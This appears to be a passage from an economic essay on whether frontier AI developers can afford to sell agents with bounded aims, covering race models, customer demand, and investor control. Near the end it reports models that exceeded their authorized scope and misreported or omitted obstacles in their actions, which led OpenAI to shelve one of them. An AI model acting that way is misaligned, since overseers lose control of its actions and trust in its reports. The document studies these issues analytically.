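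Large savings can outweigh the trouble of switching. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. For companies, the strongest tie to a provider may be the software that coordinates their agents. This software schedules the agents' work, controls their access to files and tools, and handles errors, so a company that has built its agents around one platform has more to redo if it leaves. In the survey Marshall describes, 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's.

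Switching costs protect developers that already have customers. They would give an established developer some time to introduce bounds, but would hinder a new company that wanted to sell bounded agents from the start.

### Could customers pay for limits?

So far a bound has been something customers put up with. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which customers pay for safety. One developer sells access to a model, and several competing firms use it in their own products. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies put the model in a chatbot, which might give bad legal advice about canceling a booking. If it does, the agency's reputation suffers but the developer's doesn't. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

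The developer first decides how much to invest in safety training. Each agency then negotiates its fee, adds safety training of its own if it wants to, and decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is how much safety data the developer collects, k is how much the agency adds, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the extra cost from incomplete training. It starts at b and shrinks as the data grows, at a rate set by β. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data helps an agency less than data about its own business.

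Each agency has a target level of safety, beyond which more training would cost more than it saves. If the target is 100 and the developer's work contributes 60, the agency adds 40. A little more effort by the developer then saves the agency money but doesn't make the final product safer. The product becomes safer only if the developer's work alone exceeds the agency's target.

Bargaining keeps the developer from earning the full value of its safety work. Suppose both sides have equal bargaining power and agencies pay a fixed subscription. While the agencies still add their own training, the developer receives half of what it saves them. If ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize everyone's combined profit. Charging by the token makes this worse because it also discourages the agencies from using the model.

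Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so it gains more from safety than the industry as a whole does. In Tsoy's model, γ measures how similar the agencies' products are, from 0 to 1. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, an agency gains 2.3 times as much from lower costs as the industry does. If β is 1, its safety target is then 53% higher than the level that would maximize the industry's profit. But going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by 17%, because each earns less. The developer's investment increases with the number of agencies, since the same training benefits all of them.

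Restraint could plausibly be profitable in this way, but in Tsoy's model more safety training never makes the system less useful, whereas bounding its aim may. Suppose a bound saves an agency €10,000 a month in accidents and costs it €6,000 in lost bookings. The agency would pay up to €4,000 more a month for the bounded system, which is a negative performance gap. If the two figures were reversed, it would want a €4,000 discount.

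Tsoy also assumes a single developer. With several developers, an agency could threaten to buy from a rival, so a developer could charge extra only for being safer than the agency's next-best choice. If all developers offered the same bound, none could charge extra for it.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and that matters most for the designs AI safety researchers have in mind. A travel agency pays to avoid its own losses, but it has little reason to pay for protection against an agent that harms strangers unless courts or regulators make the agency liable. Customers may therefore pay for spending caps and restricted access, but much less for a system that doesn't push its objective to extremes.

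There is little direct evidence that customers pay for limits. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, attributes the heavy use of expensive models to better quality or a trust advantage, but doesn't separate the two. Companies can also impose limits themselves. A third of the 169 companies in Marshall's survey expected to coordinate their agents using both the model provider's software and other software, and such software can restrict what any agent can access. It can't as easily limit how hard an agent tries, so an agent that stops once the result is good enough might still offer something the software doesn't. But while a buyer can easily check a spending cap, verifying that an agent doesn't maximize would be much harder.

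### Where a performance gap would cost least

Many customers already choose models well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues compared uses in November and early December 2025, when the best available model scored over 0.7 on their index. The average score of the models people used was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Nine-tenths of all tokens went to models that scored no more than about 0.6. Top performance was evidently not worth its price to these customers, but they usually paid less for the weaker models, so their choices don't prove that they would accept one at the same price.

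Translation offers little room for a weaker product, although it looks like the safest place for one. A developer can survive a product gap worth only a share of its markup, and that markup is limited because customers paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens. One developer also dominated the market, which had a Herfindahl index close to 0.8. A bounded aim would change very little anyway, because a translation ends when the text does.

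Programming agents can work for hours with a lot of freedom, so a bound would matter more for them than for less autonomous products. Customers also pay enough to leave the developer a decent markup, but they buy the models closest to the frontier. How much a bound would reduce the product's value to them depends on what it limits. An agent that runs on the best model and stops when the software passes its tests might satisfy most customers, but a tight limit on time or computing power could make it fail at the difficult jobs they pay the most for.

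Agents as a group now rely less on expensive models. In January 2026, a million tokens on OpenRouter cost $1.00 when used by agents and $0.82 when used by people. By November, those figures had fallen to $0.12 and $0.41. Part of the drop for agents may come from caching, because they reread the same text so often. But open-weight models also took over much of the agents' work, which suggests that many companies will accept less than the best model if the saving is large enough.

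Bounded-aim designs probably have the best prospects in jobs that have a clear end and in which mistakes are expensive for the customer, such as paying invoices, issuing refunds or updating records. An agent that pays invoices loses little by not looking for a cleverer way to pay them. Vercel reports that back-office agents do the most expensive work per token on its gateway, so these customers have money to spend, although it is unclear from the data whether they are paying for care or for raw capability.

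## Whether a few close rivals relax or race harder

Even if customers would accept a bounded agent, a frontier developer may refuse to sell one because it is also competing to build far more capable AI. If the first company to succeed wins an enormous prize, each company has a reason to put all its spare money into the race. Two evenly matched developers might then compete harder than twenty small ones. This is the main challenge to the idea that concentration gives developers slack they could use to build AI with bounded aims.

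Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises with each extra unit it invests in winning, if its rivals' investment stays the same. There is no pressure if chance alone decides the winner, or if a competitor is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. Suppose €100 million of extra research raises a developer's chance of having next year's best model from 50% to 60% if it is level with its only rival, but from 2% to 3% if it is far behind. The pressure is ten times as great when the developer is level. As pressure rises, Dafoe expects some competitors to drop out and the rest to spend more on winning and less on other things they value, which could include bounded aims.

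This definition doesn't include the number of competitors. Two companies may face almost no pressure if one is years ahead, and a great deal if they are level. Companies at the frontier have overtaken each other often enough to suggest that the slope is steep there.

### Why level rivals innovate most

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found a similar pattern in ordinary industries. In its model, tougher competition encourages evenly matched firms to innovate but discourages firms that lag behind.

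Suppose two evenly matched firms each earn €10 million a year when competition is weak, and a firm that pulls ahead earns €14 million, so pulling ahead is worth €4 million a year. If tougher competition cuts the matched firms' profits to €2 million but leaves the leader's at €14 million, pulling ahead is worth €12 million. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to innovate than before, because it would earn €2 million after catching up instead of €10 million.

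Tougher competition also leaves fewer firms level, because level rivals try harder to pull ahead of each other. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first, while many firms are still level, and falls later, when most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in the patents of British firms, and the curve was steeper in industries where firms were closer to level. They also predicted that firms would innovate more under pressure from debt, especially where competition was weak, so debt may partly substitute for competition.

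For a frontier developer, innovation mostly means building the next model, so a developer that is level with its rivals and has €1 billion to spare has a strong reason to spend it on that model. A laggard may have less reason to innovate, but it won't necessarily be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development.

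### How many teams, and what they know of each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

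Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. It also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

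Dafoe's slope is 1/μ in this case, whether there are two teams or five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a team's own carelessness only matters if that team wins.

In the next case, every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the strongest team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so its probability of success would be at most s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader can choose that level of safety without losing its lead. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a leader that is level with its rival takes no precautions.

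In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Fewer teams are safer in all three cases here, but adding teams lowers the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

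Frontier developers know a lot about each other's capabilities from public models and benchmarks, although they know less about unreleased ones. Their situation looks most like the case where every team's capability is known, in which the number of teams affects risk only through the size of the lead. With μ at 2, the best of two teams leads by 0.67 on average and the best of five by 0.33. But two evenly matched teams are in more danger than five with a clear leader. The enmity in the table is also extreme for companies, since at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With e at 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nothing about capabilities falls from 60% to 20%.

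### Speed and safety from the same budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" if it wins. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

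They also find a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI, and above which it expects to lose but races anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

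The following sketch is not their model, but it gives the same pattern and shows one way it can arise. Each of n equal firms spends a share σ of its resources on speed, and its chance of reaching AGI in a given year is proportional to that spending. AGI built this way causes doom with probability σ. Otherwise the winner gets V and the others get nothing. Doom costs every firm D. When AGI arrives, the average firm can therefore expect

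A = (1 − σ)V/n − σD.

If no firm can gain by changing its own σ, then

2σ(V + D) = V − kA.

Here k lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 if resources are so scarce that AGI is far off, and close to 1 if they are so plentiful that AGI is imminent.

Suppose the prize is as large as the loss from doom. The table shows the risk of doom.

| Number of firms | Scarce resources | Plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|
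| Two | 25% | 20% |
| Three | 25% | 25% |
| Five | 25% | 29% |

The critical size in this example is three firms, where A is zero. With two firms, A is positive. More resources bring a good outcome closer for both, so each has less to gain from hurrying and can move some resources to safety. With five firms, A is negative. More resources bring a bad outcome closer, and a firm can improve its prospects only by winning, so it spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

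The five firms would still not quit. With plentiful resources, each can expect to lose 0.14 times the prize by racing, but 0.29 times the prize if it quit while the others carried on as before.

The right-hand column also shows that fragmentation is dangerous because a firm gives up more by slowing down when it has more rivals who could take the prize. A firm with no rivals would eventually win it anyway.

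This matters for the slack argument because extra resources are a form of slack. Some of the extra money makes AI safer if there are few enough firms, but above a critical number of firms it makes the race more dangerous. Nobody knows what that number is for real developers. In the sketch it is 2 + V/D, so it falls toward two as the harm from doom (D) grows relative to the value of the prize (V).

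Assuming a fixed pool seems reasonable for chips and expert researchers over a year or two. When Inflection AI stopped competing, most of its staff moved to Microsoft, so they stayed in the industry. The assumption is less reasonable for money, since a new developer can bring in investors who would not have funded the others.

### Releasing now or testing first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when two firms release their systems, each of which may turn out to be unsafe. A firm can release in the first period and learn from the results whether its system is safe, or it can run private tests and decide in the second period whether to release. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays liability and then withdraws it. If both firms release at once, they share the market and the liability equally. If only one does and its system is safe, it has a first-mover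 advantage, because it keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

The next table applies their formulas to two sets of invented numbers. A safe system earns €100 million per period for the whole market, an unsafe one costs €100 million, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. In the race example, the risk is 55%, tests are perfect and a first mover keeps 80% of the market. In the waiting example, the risk is 59%, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems and a first mover keeps 60%.

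| What the firm and its rival do | Firm's expected profit, race example | Firm's expected profit, waiting example |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | €22.5 million | €9.9 million |
| Both release now | €17.5 million | €11.5 million |
| Firm releases, rival tests | €26.0 million | €6.6 million |
| Firm tests, rival releases | €9.0 million | €16.4 million |

In the race example, each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and each earns €5 million less than if both had tested. Choi and his co-authors call this a race to the bottom. A monopolist facing the same risk, with the same tests available, would test before releasing.

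In the waiting example, by contrast, each firm wants the other to release first, because the rival's success or failure reveals more than an imperfect test does. Neither releases, although both would earn more if both did. "Too little entry" here means too little as measured by the firms' joint profit. If the harm to the public is large enough and the two periods count equally, society is better off when both wait.

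A larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely. If the first mover kept only 60% of the market in the race example, both firms would test first.

Correlated risk can encourage early release. A first-mover advantage is worth having only if the rival's system is also safe, since otherwise the rival won't be in the market. In the race example, both systems are safe with a probability of 45%, which would fall to 20% if the risks were independent. Each firm would then release now only if it expected the other to do so, and both could also settle on waiting. Choi and colleagues describe an early release in that situation as driven by "fear of missing out". When tests are poor, correlation can instead encourage waiting, because it makes the rival's experience more informative.

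Choi and his co-authors trace first-mover advantage to data from users, AI that speeds up work on the next model, economies of scale and switching costs. Switching costs protect an established developer that adds a bound, but they also give developers more reason to sign up customers before their rivals do. The protected developer may therefore be the one that raced hardest to win those customers.

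### Restricting the AI itself

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, comes closest to bounded-aim designs. Each of his N developers chooses x, which measures what its AI may do independently. A higher x makes the AI more competitive, but if any developer's x exceeds an unknown critical level, a catastrophe hits everyone. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins the prize with probability

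x_i^α / Σ x_j^α,

where the sum runs over all developers. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. If one of two developers sets its x 10% higher than the other's, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

All developers end up with the same restrictions, even if they weigh winning against safety differently. The loosest system determines the risk, so a developer with tighter restrictions lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It then loosens them until they match the others'. The developer that values winning most therefore limits how tight the shared restrictions can be.

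In this contest, Dafoe's slope for level developers is α(N − 1)/(N²x). The fraction (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Polborn works through an example in which the risk rises in proportion to x and winning is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. His formula gives these risks:

| Number of developers | Risk if α = 3 | Risk if α = 30 |
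|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.7% | 42% |
| Five | 4.5% | 32% |
| Ten | 2.6% | 21% |

These are the lowest risks the developers can sustain. They could also all end up with no restrictions, since none of them gains by being the only careful one. A single developer would have no rivals and could keep x at a safe level. Concentration therefore helps if it leaves one developer, but the danger is greatest with two.

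### Does having fewer firms make restraint cheaper?

| Model | What a developer chooses | Effect of fewer firms on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety precautions | Usually cheaper |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Share of resources for safety | Cheaper |
| Choi and colleagues | Time of release | One firm may wait where two would race |
| Polborn | Restrictions on the AI | Dearer from ten down to two, cheapest with one |

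The models agree that a single developer has the most freedom but disagree about whether two are better than ten. Much of the disagreement comes from how much a developer has to take into account the risk it creates. In Armstrong's model, a careless team does harm only if it wins, so with ten teams it can ignore most of the danger it adds. In Polborn's model, a careless developer can cause a catastrophe even if it would have lost the contest, so adding rivals reduces what a developer gains from carelessness much more than what it risks.

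*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further than either, arguing that even an enormous risk of catastrophe doesn't deter the race. Every player bears the catastrophe, so the risk cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy.

Armstrong's assumption fits better if the harm comes from whichever company first builds an AI powerful enough to take control. Polborn's fits better if many companies sell agents at the same time and any of them could cause a disaster. The second case seems more realistic for agents on sale today, which is worrying for a market with two or three leaders.

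*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) supports the more common view that extra labs make each lab race harder, provided that the total hazard doesn't depend on how many labs share the research. But even a few labs can race hard. In the paper's example, three racing labs get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much they put into research.

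A small number of firms may still find it easier to hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that continuously choose their speed and can respond to each other. It finds that evenly matched firms can both pause without government help if their capabilities aren't too far above a safety threshold, but race beyond that point. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient owners all make a pause easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work is nearly as fast as development.

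Developers also seem to prefer limits on the whole industry to limits on themselves alone. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in September 2026 OpenAI was calling for someone to slow the race it was competing in. UChicago Harris points out that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The same firm could refuse to bound its own systems while its rivals left theirs unbounded.

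### From safety effort to bounded aims

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints on AI. Most of the race models support this only indirectly, because they concern safety work or release dates and leave out the AI's aims. Polborn's model is the exception, though its variable x measures how much an AI may do on its own, which is closer to a limit on scope than to a target at which the AI stops.

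Safety work uses researchers and chips that could have gone into the next model, whereas a bound may take few resources to impose and can even save computing power. Its main cost is lost revenue. A bound that cut Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 by 5% would have cost it $850 million, about 9% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure. That would hurt in a close race, but a bound that customers barely noticed would take almost nothing from the money available for racing. The conclusion that a race crowds out safety work therefore applies to bounds only to the extent that their weaker performance reduces sales.

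Results about release dates apply less well to bounded aims. A company that releases late can't get the lost months back, but it may be able to lift a bound within days if a rival starts winning its customers, so it has less reason to lift the bound in advance. But rivals have little reason to trust a bound that it can lift so quickly. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a credible commitment to caution can lead competitors to slow down as well. A developer that wanted this effect would need a bound that outsiders could check and that was hard to remove.

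A developer can also bound the systems it sells without bounding the ones it uses internally. In the race models, much of the prize goes to whoever builds the next generation first. Building it first increasingly depends on AI agents working inside the company. A customer's invoice agent hardly affects the race, so a developer under great pressure might still sell a bounded one, but it would find it much harder to justify limiting the agents that do its research. If the race models are right, developers are probably most likely to drop bounded aims in internal research, where outsiders are also least likely to notice.

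### Why two developers may still have more slack than ten

A developer can race hard and still make a profit. Suppose N developers compete for a €10 billion prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on the race, as in Polborn's formula with α = 1. Unlike in his model, spending costs money and there is no catastrophe. If each developer maximizes its expected profit, it spends (N − 1)/N² of the prize and expects a profit of 1/N² of it.

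Each developer then spends €2.5 billion if there are two and €0.9 billion if there are ten. With only two, each races harder but also expects to keep more, €2.5 billion compared with €0.1 billion.

Suppose one developer bounds its systems, and this makes its spending 20% less effective while its rivals spend the same as before. With one rival, its expected profit falls by 22%, to €1.9 billion. With nine rivals, it expects to lose €84 million. This agrees with the earlier result that the break-even gap depends mainly on how much of a developer's profit goes to fixed costs. Race spending acts like a fixed cost here, and it equals half of each developer's expected winnings with one rival and 90% with nine.

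When there are few rivals, they can both compete harder and have more to spare, so the slack argument still holds, but in a weaker form. A developer could afford to keep the bound, but it would have to give up the extra profit from removing it.

Even this slack disappears if the prize goes almost entirely to whoever is slightly ahead. If α is 2 instead of 1, each of the two developers spends €5 billion and expects no profit. A developer whose bound made its spending 20% less effective would then expect to lose €1.1 billion.

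## Investors, control and what developers have done with their discretion

A developer that keeps its customers despite a performance gap still has to satisfy the people who fund it. Suppose a bounded-aim agent earns €80 million a year and an unbounded one would earn €100 million. The developer can survive on €80 million, but shareholders who want the other €20 million may replace its managers, and lenders may refuse to fund its next model. Its freedom to choose the bounded-aim design therefore depends partly on where its money comes from and who can overrule its managers.

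### Free cash flow and debt

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers tend to waste free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Shareholders would like the company to pay it out, but managers often prefer to keep it and build a bigger company. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which earned huge sums after prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring when the returns no longer justified it, and they bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil bought the parent company of the department store chain Montgomery Ward.

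Jensen thought debt could prevent this. Managers can promise a higher dividend and cancel it in a bad year, but lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it stops paying them. If a company with €100 million of free cash flow owes its lenders €90 million a year, its managers have only €10 million left to waste.

Michael Jensen thought debt mattered less as a check on managers in fast-growing companies with many profitable projects and little spare cash, because these companies have to keep returning to investors, who can judge the managers and their plans each time. Frontier developers mostly fit this description, although investors have recently given some of them so much money at once that they may not have to return soon.

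### What Anthropic's accounts leave over

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in the autumn of 2026, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two items, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than a long contract, and had recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

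Whether the company had any slack depends on which costs one counts:

| Costs counted | Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All operating costs | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| All except the donation program | $1.4 billion | 8% |
| All except the donation program and pay in shares | $2.5 billion | 15% |

On the most generous measure, Anthropic could have lost about 15% of its revenue, or given every customer a 15% discount to make up for a bound, before its profit disappeared, assuming none of its costs fell. That discount would be €3 on a €20 subscription, about the same gap the developer with heavy fixed costs could survive in the earlier invented example. The margin has fallen from 19% a quarter earlier, and price cuts and discounts have since taken about $600 million off revenue.

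Outside money gives Anthropic much more room to operate at a loss. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had received $91.6 billion from its public share sale and another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies that bought non-voting shares. That money could cover its operating losses for about 50 years at the third quarter's rate.

But Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion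 in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even with the money from the share sales, it could pay for only about 30% of its commitments, so customers or new investors will have to pay for the rest.

These contracts restrict managers much as debt does in Jensen's account, because the company has to pay whether or not its plans succeed. They can also remove slack that a company seems to have today. Suppose a developer has €10 billion in annual revenue, expects it to double every year, and signs contracts now to buy €25 billion of computing power in two years' time. If its other costs take a fifth of revenue, it will have €7 billion left over in that year. If a bound on its product slows growth to 70% a year, it will lose about €2 billion.

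In Jensen's account, debt makes managers pay spare cash to investors, whereas these contracts make them spend it on computing power. The contracts stop managers from living a quiet life, but they also commit the company to growth. Anthropic could presumably soften the effect by selling some unused capacity if computing power stayed scarce.

Some of its investors also profit directly from that growth. The buyers of the non-voting shares included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which sell computing services or chips. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone. Google has no vote on what Anthropic builds, but it earns more if Anthropic's agents use more computing power, and it also sells competing models. An agent that stops early wouldn't obviously appeal to such an investor.

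### Who could overrule the founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other interests against profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists what they must balance: shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The legal form gives directors an argument for selling a less profitable product but doesn't require them to sell one.

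Anthropic's voting rules make it hard for investors to object. A single share, which the seven founders own through a joint company, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Everyone who bought stock on the public market holds the other 49.9% between them. Anthropic tells these buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They can sell their shares, which may hurt employees paid partly in shares and make it more expensive for the company to raise money later.

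The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company's success. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust gets a majority by also nominating the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that the trust can't decide everyday matters and may not be able to remove a majority of directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

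If the founders wanted to sell bounded-aim systems, outside shareholders probably couldn't stop them, and a rival couldn't buy the company against their will and remove the bounds. Giroud and Mueller's study of takeover laws suggests that this kind of protection gives managers slack mainly where product competition is weak. But the founders' extra votes disappear if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days, and the founders can change their minds long before that.

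Investors didn't seem to mind having so little say. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value Anthropic less because of its duty to the public. But its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offer price could already have included a discount for weak voting rights, though, so the company's independence may still have reduced what investors paid.

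### Other ways to pay for the frontier

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and since October 2025 its nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint and remove its directors. But formal control can mean little in practice. In 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. A board that wanted to impose bounded aims against the wishes of staff and investors could meet the same resistance, though the 2023 dispute wasn't about such aims.

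In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly 70 times the annualized revenue he expected by the end of that year. A few months later, the company reportedly told investors the figure was about $600 billion through 2030. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is about 14 times its revenue run rate in July 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but both companies have agreed to payments they can cover only with continued growth or new investment.

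Google's position is very different. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns more than $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising, and Google's two founders hold about half of Alphabet's votes. Google could sell a bounded agent at a loss for years without raising money from investors. Alphabet's earnings are free cash flow in Jensen's sense, except that Google now has an enormous project to spend them on.

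Google once used its slack to hold back a language model. It presented the chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the general public for more than a year and a half, while nobody else was selling such a product. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that a large company risked more damage to its reputation than a startup did and had to be more careful. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It still had its advertising profits then, so a lack of money can't explain the change.

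### When developers held back

Anthropic made a similar choice with its first model. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the AI race. ChatGPT came out that November and reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. Claude went on sale in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first and, plausibly, much of the consumer market. It was still earning more than OpenAI by 2026, so the delay didn't prevent it from remaining a frontier developer.

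In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a model the company called too dangerous to release still went to forty companies and then leaked. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else only briefly, since ordinary customers could buy a newer model, Fable 5, by June. Its total revenue grew by about 144% in the quarter when the restriction began, but could have grown even faster without it.

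OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to bounded aims because of the model's faults. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

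OpenAI gave up a model that *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes as an expected major improvement, especially at working without human help. However, OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month, so it still had a new product to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

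OpenAI's sales don't seem to have suffered. In October, when the shelved model should have been on sale, Ramp's customers increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens faster than their spending on Anthropic's. The case is only weak evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. Few businesses would want an agent that ignores its permissions and misreports what it did, so a company that cared only about profit might also have shelved the model.

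Anthropic lost business in February 2026 when it refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labeled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute.

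Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had been worth up to $200 million, or about 1.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. It kept to its refusal for months, which it could easily afford as long as the dispute didn't drive away many private customers. This is probably the best recent evidence that a frontier developer will use slack to keep a restriction. But the restriction covered what customers may do with a model, not how far an agent doing permitted work could pursue its objective.

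### When they gave way

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors carried on. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for a delay if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant.

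That condition closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the size of a team's lead limits the precautions it can take without falling behind. The condition would rarely hold in a market where the leaders keep changing places.

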